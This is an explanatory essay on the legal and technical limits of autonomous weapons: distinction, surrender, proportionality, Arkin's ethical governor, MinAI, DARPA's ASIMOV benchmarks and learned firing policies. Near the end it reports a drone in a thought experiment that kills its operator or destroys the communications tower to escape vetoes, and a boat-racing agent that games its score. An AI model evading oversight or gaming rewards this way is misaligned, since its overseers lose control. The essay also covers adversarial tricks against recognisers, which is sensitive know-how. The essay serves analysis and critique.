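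Objects can also change status. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship nearly always meets this test. A hotel meets it only while troops are staying there, and a bridge may meet it because enemy forces are about to cross, which an attacker can know only by working out what the enemy intends. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the sound of a type of military submarine with one that targets a type of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but fleeing civilians may be driving the type of truck that the second one targets.

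### A 95% recogniser in a crowd

A machine that recognises combatants fairly well may still flag mostly civilians. Suppose a drone observes 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are combatants, and it correctly flags 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. It would then flag 19 combatants and 49 civilians.

- Combatants flagged: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- Civilians flagged: 0.05 × 980 = 49
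- Share of flagged people who are lawful targets: 19 ÷ (19 + 49) = 28%

The result is so poor because civilians outnumber combatants 49 to 1, so a small error rate among civilians produces more flags than a high success rate among combatants. Catching every combatant would barely help, since only 20 of the 69 people flagged (29%) would be lawful targets.

The false-flag rate matters far more. For 90% of flagged people to be lawful targets, the drone may flag only one civilian for every nine combatants. With 19 combatants flagged, that allows about 2.1 of the 980 civilians, so the recogniser's false-flag rate would have to fall from one civilian in 20 to about one in 460, or roughly 0.2%.

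| Combatants among 1,000 people | False-flag rate | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Flagged people who are lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 1% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 19 | about 2 | 91% |
| 500 | 5% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

In the last row, the original recogniser performs well in a place where half the people are combatants. A commander therefore learns little from a manufacturer's accuracy figure without knowing how many civilians are in the area. The law does not set 90% as a threshold, and at that level one in ten of the people flagged would still be a civilian.

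A second check would help if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If the drone ran an independent test with the same error rates on the 68 people it had flagged, about 18 combatants and 2.5 civilians would remain, and 88% of them would be lawful targets. But a spade that looks like a rifle in one image will probably look like a rifle in the next, so the second check would have to use a different kind of evidence, such as where the man carrying it came from or what he does over the following hour.

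A soldier with the same error rates would do just as badly, though soldiers can also question people or ask a local guide. In war, the enemy will also try to fool the machine. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

Lawyers disagree about what follows from poor recognition. Human Rights Watch claimed in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians. Schmitt replied that he and the organisation usually found common ground on key issues, but not on this one.

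Schmitt and Thurnher argue that autonomous weapons would not be unlawful in themselves even if they could not tell military targets from civilian ones. The law bans a weapon as indiscriminate by nature only if nobody could use it discriminately in any of its intended circumstances. They compare autonomous weapons with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit military targets in cities reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, an army could lawfully use a weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus against a tank formation far from any civilians.

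The argument seems right, but Schmitt and Thurnher concede a lot by accepting that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities is unlawful in itself unless it can distinguish civilians from combatants. They therefore agree with Human Rights Watch about the case that worries people most. They disagree about whether engineers can give weapons this ability, and whether to ban the weapons before they do.

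They also argue that the law may not demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons that people operate. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq at close range to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. When the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew thought it was descending to attack. These cases show that people under stress can be worse than instruments at identifying aircraft, but not that instruments can judge why a civilian is carrying a crate of ammunition.

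*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports that critics also consider some autonomous weapons too unpredictable for attackers to take proper precautions. The ICRC says that using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain is like firing blind. A low average error rate does not answer this objection if the commander cannot tell under what conditions the errors will occur. For instance, if a weapon makes all its mistakes at dusk, using it at noon is acceptable only if someone knows about that pattern.

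### Surrender and wounds

Under Additional Protocol I, nobody may attack a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Sparrow takes this to mean that recognising surrender requires recognising intentions, not postures. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, and he must intend to signal this so clearly that it would be unreasonable or negligent to miss it.

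According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down his rifle before raising his hands may look much the same in sensor data as one about to aim it.

Wounded soldiers are harder still, because they may give no signal. One may lie unconscious, another may wave his arms in pain, and a third may crawl towards the enemy's lines for treatment, which could look like an attack. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, said in November 2026 that autonomous weapons with current technology do not understand such contextual signals the way a person does, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that the heads of the UN and the ICRC had made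 the same point in August.

Feigned surrender is the hardest case. Soldiers who pretend to surrender in order to attack commit *perfidy*, the abuse of the law's protections to gain an advantage. If a weapon spared everyone with raised hands, soldiers could raise their hands whenever it appeared and resume fighting once it left. A weapon might detect that a unit had signalled surrender and then opened fire. But Sparrow points out that if the unit signalled surrender again, the weapon could lawfully attack only with very high confidence that both signals were tricks.

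An army could instead accept that it will sometimes be tricked. A robot has no life to protect, so its owner could program it to spare anyone who signals surrender, even though some enemies would escape. This looks like the best rule available, but it would be difficult to keep. If the other side exploited it every day, commanders would want to loosen it, and loosening it would harm the soldiers who really wanted to surrender.

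Recognising the signal is also only one part of handling a surrender. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, published by DCAF, a Geneva centre on security governance, divides surrender into an attempt, a processing stage and completion. A drone cannot search prisoners or march them to the rear. Sparrow notes that if no troops arrive to take custody, soldiers who surrendered to a machine would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Each army might then come to suspect every surrender to a machine, which he thinks would be disastrous.

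How often may a machine get this wrong? Sparrow offers three possible standards:

- It recognises surrender as often as soldiers actually do in war.
- It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check.
- It comes close to never attacking anyone who has surrendered.

People who judge the rules of war by the suffering they prevent should accept the lowest standard, because a robot that met it would do no more harm than the soldier it replaced. But anyone who thinks a surrendering soldier has a right to protection should want at least the middle standard. Sparrow does not choose between the standards. The lowest would be difficult to apply, because it requires a record of how often soldiers fail to recognise surrender.

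He also examines several ways around the problem. A weapon could attack only those who are firing, but enemy troops would stop firing when it came near, which they may lawfully do. It could aim only at equipment, but a shot that disables a tank's gun may kill the crew. Armies could issue electronic beacons that broadcast surrender. These might suit ships and aircraft, but few insurgents would have one, and a soldier who lost his could not surrender.

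A better approach is to shorten the time between launch and impact. Sparrow says a weapon is on a *tight leash* if it strikes soon after launch at one of a few targets that its user is already watching. The user can check for surrender before firing. A heavy torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and if the ship surrenders in that time, sinking it is tragic but not a crime. A weapon on a *long leash* may search a wide area for weeks for any warship, and nobody checks whether the one it finds has surrendered. If launching such a weapon counts as attacking everything it might hit, the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered rises with the number of possible targets, however good the weapon's recognition is. Sparrow says he is conflicted about this use.

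The ban on denying quarter could settle some cases. The ICRC argues that deploying swarms of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds could breach the ban, because the weapons could be expected to strike many people already out of the fight. Sparrow finds the ban ambiguous. It may oblige commanders to keep surrender possible, or it may only forbid them to rule surrender out on purpose. Commanders who use such weapons but sincerely wish the weapons could recognise surrender would break the ban only on the first reading.

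### Why no formula settles proportionality

Proportionality requires comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage. The harm consists of deaths, injuries and damaged buildings, while the advantage may be a gap in an air defence or a day's delay to an enemy advance. The two have no common unit, and the treaty requires that the harm not be "excessive" but gives no way to convert one into the other. A programmer could assign weights to both and have a machine compare the totals, but in choosing the weights the programmer would already be making the judgment that the law requires.

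The military advantage of an attack also changes quickly. Destroying a bridge may offer a large advantage an hour before an armoured column reaches it and almost none after the column has crossed. Sassòli (2014) therefore concludes in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that an autonomous weapon would need constant updates on military advantage, both to apply proportionality and to decide what counts as a military objective. This condition is hard to meet because armies most want autonomy when jamming has cut the link that would carry the updates.

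Armies do calculate part of the comparison. In collateral damage estimation, analysts estimate how many civilians a strike would kill or injure, using the weapon's blast radius and likely miss distance, the strength of nearby buildings, and the number of people usually inside them at that hour. Software can do this, perhaps more consistently than a tired staff officer. But the estimate covers only civilian harm, and not all of it. The ICRC holds that attackers must also count indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, which would include patients who die because a strike cut their hospital's electricity. People would still have to supply the value of the target, even if they used Arkin's collateral damage algorithm.

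A commander may also set a limit on expected civilian deaths, which a programmer could easily put into a firing rule. A limit of five would allow a strike on one sentry that would probably kill four civilians, though that strike is very likely excessive. The same limit would forbid a strike that would probably kill six, even if the target were a headquarters directing a major offensive and the strike might be lawful. Such a limit is a policy about how much risk a force will accept or who must approve it, and the legal test still has to be applied to each attack. Only a limit of zero expected harm to civilians and civilian property would guarantee a proportionate attack, because there would be no expected harm to weigh.

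The lawyer Sebastian Wuschka argued that using autonomous weapons will necessarily violate proportionality, because machines cannot weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015) agrees that armies cannot currently delegate this judgment to machines, but denies that every use is therefore unlawful. This objection holds wherever a person can make the judgment before launch.

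Weighing possible strikes in advance is easier when they form part of one plan. Several states, including Britain and Germany, hold that attackers should judge military advantage from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts that when a force sends loitering munitions against radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system, it may consider how destroying each radar helps that assault. But if a weapon roams a region destroying unrelated vehicles, someone must weigh each strike separately, which requires knowing which vehicle it will hit and where.

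### Precautions that only people can take

Some precautions require choices that a firing rule cannot make. Attackers must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The ICRC says that if a feasible alternative would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike, the law may require the attacker to use it. A loitering munition's firing rule cannot make that comparison, because by the time the munition is in the air, someone has already chosen it over a piloted drone.

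Autonomy could make other precautions more feasible. Sassòli, who had seen people commit many violations in real wars, writes that his first feeling about these weapons is hope. Like Arkin, he notes that a robot can take the risk of waiting before it fires. He wants lawyers to reconsider what "feasible" means for such machines, which might make the duty to take feasible precautions stricter. If a drone can circle for an hour at no risk to its owner, an attacker has less excuse for striking in the first minute.

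Sassòli also thinks it more reasonable to expect compliance from an engineer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier under fire. This is persuasive for rules that stay the same, such as never firing on a marked ambulance that is doing its job. It is much less persuasive for proportionality and surrender, which depend on the circumstances when the weapon fires. The engineer is calm partly because he is far from the battlefield, and he cannot know in advance what those circumstances will be.

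### From the open sea to the city

The difficulty of all these judgments depends heavily on where an army uses the weapon and what it attacks.

| Setting | Identifying the target | Recognising surrender | Civilian harm to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a warship | Speed and course usually suffice | Does not arise | Usually little |
| Submerged submarine | Sound signature | Crew must surface or use an underwater telephone | Usually very little |
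| Tanks in empty desert | Shape and heat | Turret reversed, hatches open, crew outside | Little, if the area stays empty |
| Trucks on a shared road | Depends on who is using them at that moment | No standard signal | Changes with the traffic |
| Fighters in a city | Depends on conduct and intention | Signals vary and may be false | Often heavy, with indirect effects |

Armies mostly keep to the uses in the upper rows of the table. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Apart from mines, nearly all of these weapons have an operator supervising them in real time. Any good record these weapons have comes largely from settings that require few legal judgments, so it is poor evidence of how they would perform in a town.

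Civilians can enter even a simple setting such as the sea, where the Vincennes shot down an airliner. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a weapon unable to distinguish civilians must have geographical limits that keep it out of places where civilians live. It arguably needs time limits too, because few places are always empty of civilians.

In a city, civilians far outnumber combatants, so even a weapon that rarely mistakes a civilian for a fighter would wrongly target many people. Fighters may wear ordinary clothes, and a strike on one building may cut off water to a whole district. The easiest of the courses Sari describes is for a weapon to break off its attack whenever it is in doubt, but in a city it would then break off most of the time. An enemy who learned this would have good reason to move forces into cities.

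## Firing rules written by hand

People can make many legal judgments before a weapon is launched and write the results into its software as rules. Arkin's ethical governor works this way. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that fires, and is named after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype with US Army money and described it in technical reports in 2009. He told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the project ended around 2010.

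### From a proposed shot to permission

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor's task in set notation. Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make in a situation, and ρ one of them. Some responses in P are lethal. Those that break a rule form the set P<sub>unethical</sub>, and the permitted ones form P<sub>ethical</sub>. The robot's actual response must satisfy

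ρ ∉ P<sub>unethical</sub>

For any lethal response ρ that the robot proposes, the governor therefore gives

- ρ, if ρ ∈ P<sub>ethical</sub>
- ø, if ρ ∈ P<sub>unethical</sub>

where ø is the null response. In words, the governor lets a permitted shot through unchanged and turns any other shot into no action. It may also substitute a different response that the rules allow.

The hard part is sorting shots into the two sets, which the governor does with coded constraints. A *prohibition*, drawn from the law of war or the rules of engagement, forbids an attack. An *obligation*, drawn only from the rules of engagement, requires one. Each constraint has a plain-language description, a logical formula and a field that shows whether it is active. The checks run in this order:

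1. The sensors assign the target to a class, such as combatant, with a degree of certainty. Below a threshold chosen for the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
2. Software turns sensor readings, maps and intelligence into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone", the area where orders allow attacks.
3. The governor compares these statements with every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the shot.
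4. It then checks the obligations. At least one must apply, so the robot never fires merely because the law would let it.
5. A damage routine looks for a weapon and a release point that would keep civilian harm acceptable. If it finds none, the robot holds its fire.

If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.

These checks block a shot when the software is unsure about the target, but not when it lacks information about the surroundings. A prohibition takes effect only when the software has evidence that its condition is true. If a clinic is missing from the map and the sensors fail to spot it, the rule against firing near medical buildings does not block the shot.

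Arkin told Weng that his team kept machine learning out of the military design for fear that a robot would start to generalise about targets in the field. This design has the advantage that people can read every rule. For example, the main decision loop in the 2009 report went straight from minimising civilian harm to engaging the target, with no instruction to hold fire if no proportionate attack was possible. The later version adds that instruction. The separate damage routine already covered that case, but a reader could find the gap in a page of logic.

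### Weighing damage with a table

The prototype's simulated aircraft carried a chain gun, Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. Arkin's team invented figures for how likely each weapon was to destroy a target and how far away it would harm people and buildings. The damage routine starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point that would destroy the target. It discards points that break a prohibition and, from the rest, keeps the one with the least expected harm. It then compares that harm with the target's *military necessity*, a number from 1 to 5 that a person assigns.

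| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The values are hypothetical, but somebody would have to fill in such a table for any real version. Proportionality is hard to calculate, so the table records that person's judgment. In this table, no level of collateral damage rules out an attack on a level 5 target. An officer who raises a target from level 2 to level 5 changes what the weapon may do without editing its code.

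In one simulation, an enemy convoy with a necessity of 2 was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points where a bomb would damage either building. It then found a release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and permitted the attack.

The routine accepts the first weapon that passes, so it would not check whether a missile could spare the taxi. The bomb may still have been the right choice, because in the invented figures it had a 90% chance of success against a small convoy and the missile had only 20%. But the duty to take precautions requires someone to compare the two weapons.

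### A funeral in a kill zone

Arkin based another simulation on a real decision. In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. In Arkin's version, an unmanned aircraft patrolling a set route finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The aircraft's control software proposes an attack.

The governor's evidence includes four statements: the target is in the kill zone, the aircraft has identified it, it is a gathering of fighters, and it is near a cultural landmark. The governor compares these with a prohibition that applies, in effect, when the target has been identified and is near a cultural landmark. Both conditions are met, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander.

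This test ran entirely in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. Arkin's team set the simulated aircraft to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have something to block. The team also assumed correct identification, which they call "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". The simulation shows that the logic blocks a shot when the information it receives is correct, but not how often that information would be correct in a war.

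The funeral also shows how a rule can change when it is turned into code. The rule's written description forbids attacks on cultural property, while the formula forbids attacks on anything *near* it. The difference favours restraint here, but an enemy who learned of it could protect its meetings by holding them in cemeteries.

Arkin never claimed to have captured the whole law of war. He told Weng that the prototype was not meant for the field, and that such systems should have narrow tasks, like clearing a building or countering snipers. He would also limit them to high-intensity wars between states and keep them out of counter-insurgency. The funeral scenario therefore falls outside the kind of war he had in mind.

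### Overriding the governor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan let an operator reverse the governor's answer. The final permission to fire is the *exclusive or* of the governor's answer and the operator's override, so the weapon can fire if exactly one of them is "true". An override therefore forbids a shot the governor permitted, or permits one it forbade.

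One person can stop the weapon at once. Overriding the governor's refusal to fire takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must read and tick off each prohibition that the attack would break. The system would then notify higher authorities and send a record to military lawyers and international authorities. The justification is the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that leaders might override the laws of war when facing imminent catastrophe. But Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out this power entirely, so that the system can err only by not firing.

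They seem right to doubt it. Two keys protect against a rash operator, but both key-holders belong to the same army and may have the same orders. The exclusive-or rule can also permit a shot that the operator tried to stop. Suppose an operator overrides a permitted shot to stop it, and the target then surrenders. The governor's answer changes to "do not fire", and the override, if still on, reverses that to permission. To prevent this, the software would have to cancel the override whenever the governor's answer changed.

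Before a mission, a program called the *responsibility advisor* asks the operator to accept responsibility for the weapon. It works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, which the program checks.
2. The operator picks a mission that a commander has approved.
3. The screen presents each obligation to fire, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept them one at a time.
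4. The operator does the same for any prohibition that has changed since training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

This replies directly to Sparrow's argument about the responsibility gap. A court could use it to learn who launched the weapon and which rules that person had seen. It would not prove that the person understood the rules, since people often click through warnings. In the report's only test, an experimenter played an untrained user. The program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions, but the test did not measure whether the warnings changed anyone's decision.

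The design also restricts the robot's weapons after mistakes. A variable called "guilt", which implies no feeling, rises when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted, and friendly forces can raise it by criticising the robot. As the variable rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it cannot fire at all until people have reviewed the mission.

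In one simulation, a bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building, although the robot had predicted neither. On a scale with a maximum of 100, the deaths added 2 points, exceeding the permitted level of casualties added 50, and the damage to the building added 25. The total was then multiplied by 0.75 for the importance of the mission. These numbers are placeholders, but the design makes the same deaths count for less on a more important mission. The design also depends on someone finding out about the deaths.

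### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think a full governor attempts too much. They propose a simpler design called *MinAI*, for minimally just artificial intelligence. People choose the target in the ordinary way, and the weapon attacks it unless it finds something the law plainly protects, such as a Red Cross emblem, a hospital or school whose location is stored, or a signal of surrender. The software can only abort the attack, not pick a target or judge proportionality.

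This limits the harm its errors can do, because none of them adds an attack that people did not order. If the weapon misses a real emblem, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software. If it detects an emblem that isn't there, a lawful target survives. The design would not protect a family in an unmarked house, and it could do harm indirectly if commanders checked targets less carefully because they trusted the weapon to catch their mistakes.

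An enemy could simply paint a red cross on the roof of an ammunition depot, which might turn away every missile. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, and that comparing marked sites with the Red Cross's own information would expose false ones. In their design, the weapon also holds back only for *unexpected* protected objects, so it will still strike if planners already know about the cross and have concluded that it is false.

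Without that exception, the enemy could prevent an attack by painting a cross on the target. But the exception doesn't help if the enemy paints the cross after the planners last looked. It also lets the owner deliberately bomb a real hospital by listing its emblem as expected, so the protection guards only against the owner's mistakes.

An enemy might also try to fool the recogniser. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling wear to stop signs, and an image classifier labelled every one as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Similar marks might hide a real red cross from a weapon, or make it detect one that people cannot see. Another team then found that a detector, which must first locate the sign in the scene, recognised all the altered signs. Galliott and Scholz find this encouraging but want more research.

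They would publish the code and images so that others could test them and poorer countries could afford the system. This would probably improve the recogniser, but it would also let an enemy test paint patterns against it before using them.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk military research. In January 2024 it issued a call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), for ways to measure two things: how ethically difficult a military situation is, and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The programme builds no weapons. The call planned 24 months of work and judged each benchmark by three measures:

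- *Coverage* is the share of situations and systems that the benchmark can assess.
- *Repeatability* concerns how much the score moves when the situation changes slightly.
- *Compactness* is the smallest number of measurements that keeps 90% of the coverage.

DARPA wanted to test how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they recognise objects. In December 2024 it named seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the software company Kitware (DARPA, 2024). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

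The most concrete published result is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in May 2026. The team included researchers from Kitware and the simulation company Duality, which had announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025). REBAR takes the Pentagon's five principles for its AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and breaks them down into 135 things that a simulator can check, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle.

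Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100. An example table for vehicle detection rates the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty of the whole check. A drone that finds a truck in heavy rain but no fog therefore earns credit only for easy conditions. The rule is cautious, but it concerns how hard the truck is to see. The broader scale of "ethical tension" likewise runs from finding an object in an open field on a clear day to finding one among clutter in the rain. REBAR can also vary the number of bystanders, but these examples test recognition, which was not supposed to be ASIMOV's subject.

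The scores can also mislead. In a worked example, a drone passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30, the lowest difficulty, with 100% confidence. In the next run it fails the easiest check. That check drops out, so the score rises to 50 while confidence falls to 67%. The final result is 40 with 83% confidence. Diller and colleagues point out that the confidence figure reflects the failure, but a general who saw only the score would think the drone did better in the run where it failed a check.

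The REBAR demonstration used a simulated drone that searches for assets such as a mobile radar and reports them. The drone does not fire, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether a weapon's firing rule is lawful.

Researchers at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, have worked on combining ethical measures into one score, though this work may not be part of the programme. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) assume that each ethical attribute can already be measured. A computer then weights the attributes by how much each varies across simulations, and a commander chooses among the resulting options.

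This approach gives casualties less weight if they are high in every simulation, because they then do not help to tell the options apart. That makes sense for ranking options, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to attack at all.

### Changing one line of code

Even a rule that does well on a good benchmark can be easy to reverse. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed this with two humanoid robots. One played a human in a guessing game in which only one of two buttons won. The other was an assistant that knew which button was right.

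About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It rated how good each result would be for the human and for itself. The rating depended on the final distance *d*, in metres, from the losing button:

q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>)

Someone standing on the losing button got a rating of about 0.08, and someone a metre away got almost 1. The assistant then took the action with the highest total value if the gap between the best and worst actions was large enough. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that set whose rating counted.

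| Robot | Value it maximises | Human heads for the losing button | Human heads for the winning button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's rating | Points to the winning button | Does nothing |
| Competitive | Its own rating | Goes to the winning button itself | Goes to the winning button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's rating | Does nothing | Points to the losing button |

The aggressive robot differed from the ethical one only by a minus sign. It used the same predictions, including the assumption that the human would follow its advice. Any machine that can predict what would help someone can also predict what would hurt them, and Winfield called the result "hardly surprising" in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018).

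The experiment used a toy task and a "human" programmed to obey. Vanderelst and Winfield changed code they had written themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how hard the same change would be for a hacker. But a weapon's owner is in the same position as Vanderelst and Winfield, and Arkin's governor would be even easier to alter. Without writing new code, its owner could mark a prohibition as inactive, lower the certainty needed to fire, enlarge the kill zone or raise a target's military necessity. The owner could also turn a list of hospitals that the weapon must avoid into a list of hospitals to attack.

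An owner who wants to kill civilians can already do so with artillery, without altering an ethical robot's rules. But an army could load an altered rule into thousands of weapons without anyone at the front noticing and having the chance to refuse. A careful owner could also use this ease of editing to correct a bad rule quickly. Because the rules are so easy to change, a demonstration of the governor is good evidence that its owner can restrain a weapon, but not that the owner will do so next month. A rival would also struggle to check the code.

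Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They thought this would not stop a determined designer. In war, jamming could also cut the weapon off from the server, and the army that owned the weapon would probably run the server too. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that the answer has to come from legislation.

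One such law, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, already requires a *weapons review*, a state's own legal check of any new weapon. Galliott and Scholz note that, according to a 1987 commentary, the review also covers existing weapons after a change to how they function. Switching off a prohibition would arguably be such a change. The lawyers conducting a review could catch a careless edit, but they work for the government that owns the weapon.

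## Firing rules learned from data

Arkin kept machine learning out of his governor, which left every rule readable. But no programmer can write down what a tank looks like from every angle, in any light and half hidden by trees, so engineers train recognisers on examples. A handwritten rule that begins "if the target is a tank" therefore still depends on a learned part. Engineers can also use a trained system to decide when to attack, either a program rewarded for good results in a simulator or a language model. Training stores the resulting constraint in millions or billions of numbers, no single one of which represents "ambulance". To find out whether the weapon will spare ambulances, an inspector has to show it many of them and observe what it does.

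### What the training signal leaves out

To train a recogniser, people collect images and label what each one shows, such as a tank, a bus or an ambulance. The software predicts a label for each image, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the software's internal numbers to reduce it slightly. After many rounds, the recogniser gives any new image a score for each label. A person then sets a threshold for attacking. For example, the weapon may attack only if the score for "tank" is above 0.95.

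The labels leave out whatever a picture cannot show, such as who is driving a truck and so whether it is a lawful target. Unless engineers weight the errors by severity, the error formula also treats mistaking an ambulance for a tank the same as the reverse. Recognisers often give high scores to wrong answers, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that the recogniser is right 95% of the time.

A *control policy* is software that chooses a machine's next action from what its sensors detect. Engineers can train one by reinforcement learning. They run it in a simulator, add points for results they want, subtract points for results they don't want, and adjust it towards the actions that scored well. A crude score for an armed drone might be

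R = 10 × vehicles destroyed − 50 × civilians killed

This penalty discourages civilian deaths but does not forbid them. A policy that maximises R gains by attacking one vehicle whenever the expected number of civilian deaths is below 0.2, which allows almost a one-in-five chance of killing someone. It also gains by destroying six vehicles when one civilian is certain to die, because 60 − 50 is positive. A larger penalty reduces the risk to civilians that the policy will accept, but a very large one may produce a drone that never fires. Engineers can instead cap the expected number of civilian deaths, but the cap usually applies to an average over many missions, so a single mission can exceed it. The score also leaves out anything its designers forgot, and if no simulated soldier ever surrenders, the policy learns nothing about surrender.

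A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. Some developers also write down principles and have a model criticise and revise its answers to follow them. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) point out in *Testing the Limits* that the feedback can vary widely with the backgrounds of the people who give it. The feedback also covers only the text of the answers, not what happens if someone acts on them.

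A model that can state the law may still fail to apply it. Futurism's *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was* reports that someone asked the Pentagon's new chatbot about an order to fire a second missile at two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat, and the chatbot called the order clearly illegal. The account began as an anonymous Reddit post, though a military source reported getting a similar answer. The user asked directly whether the attack broke the rules. A request to find targets in an image doesn't raise the legal question, so the model has to detect the problem without being prompted.

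### Snow, decoys and loopholes

Training optimises a recogniser for accuracy on its examples and gives little assurance about how it will perform on anything unlike them. Suppose engineers train one on intact tanks in summer fields, and it correctly labels 99% of other pictures from the same collection. By February the tanks are covered in snow and their crews have welded cages over them to stop drones. The recogniser might miss these tanks or, worse, give a high "tank" score to a farmer's tractor, which also has a strange outline under snow. It may give no warning that the object is unfamiliar, because it has to divide its score among the labels it knows. Such changes keep occurring in war as each side adapts its equipment.

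An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Armies have long used decoys and camouflage, but a learned recogniser may depend on details that no person would notice, as in the experiment with altered stop signs that Galliott and Scholz discuss. Its owner may not know which details an enemy could exploit. If thousands of weapons run the same recogniser, a trick that fools one will probably fool them all, whereas soldiers differ in what deceives them.

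A control policy may also earn its reward in a way nobody intended. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

The best-known military example is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, described to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes forbade attacks. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as a simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment,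 and the air force denied running any such simulation.

An example can test the story's logic, though the story is not evidence about any weapon. Suppose the drone finds ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them.

| What the drone does | Score with no penalty | Score with a 200-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 60 | 60 |
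| Kills the operator, then attacks all ten sites | 100 | −100 |
| Destroys the tower, then attacks all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

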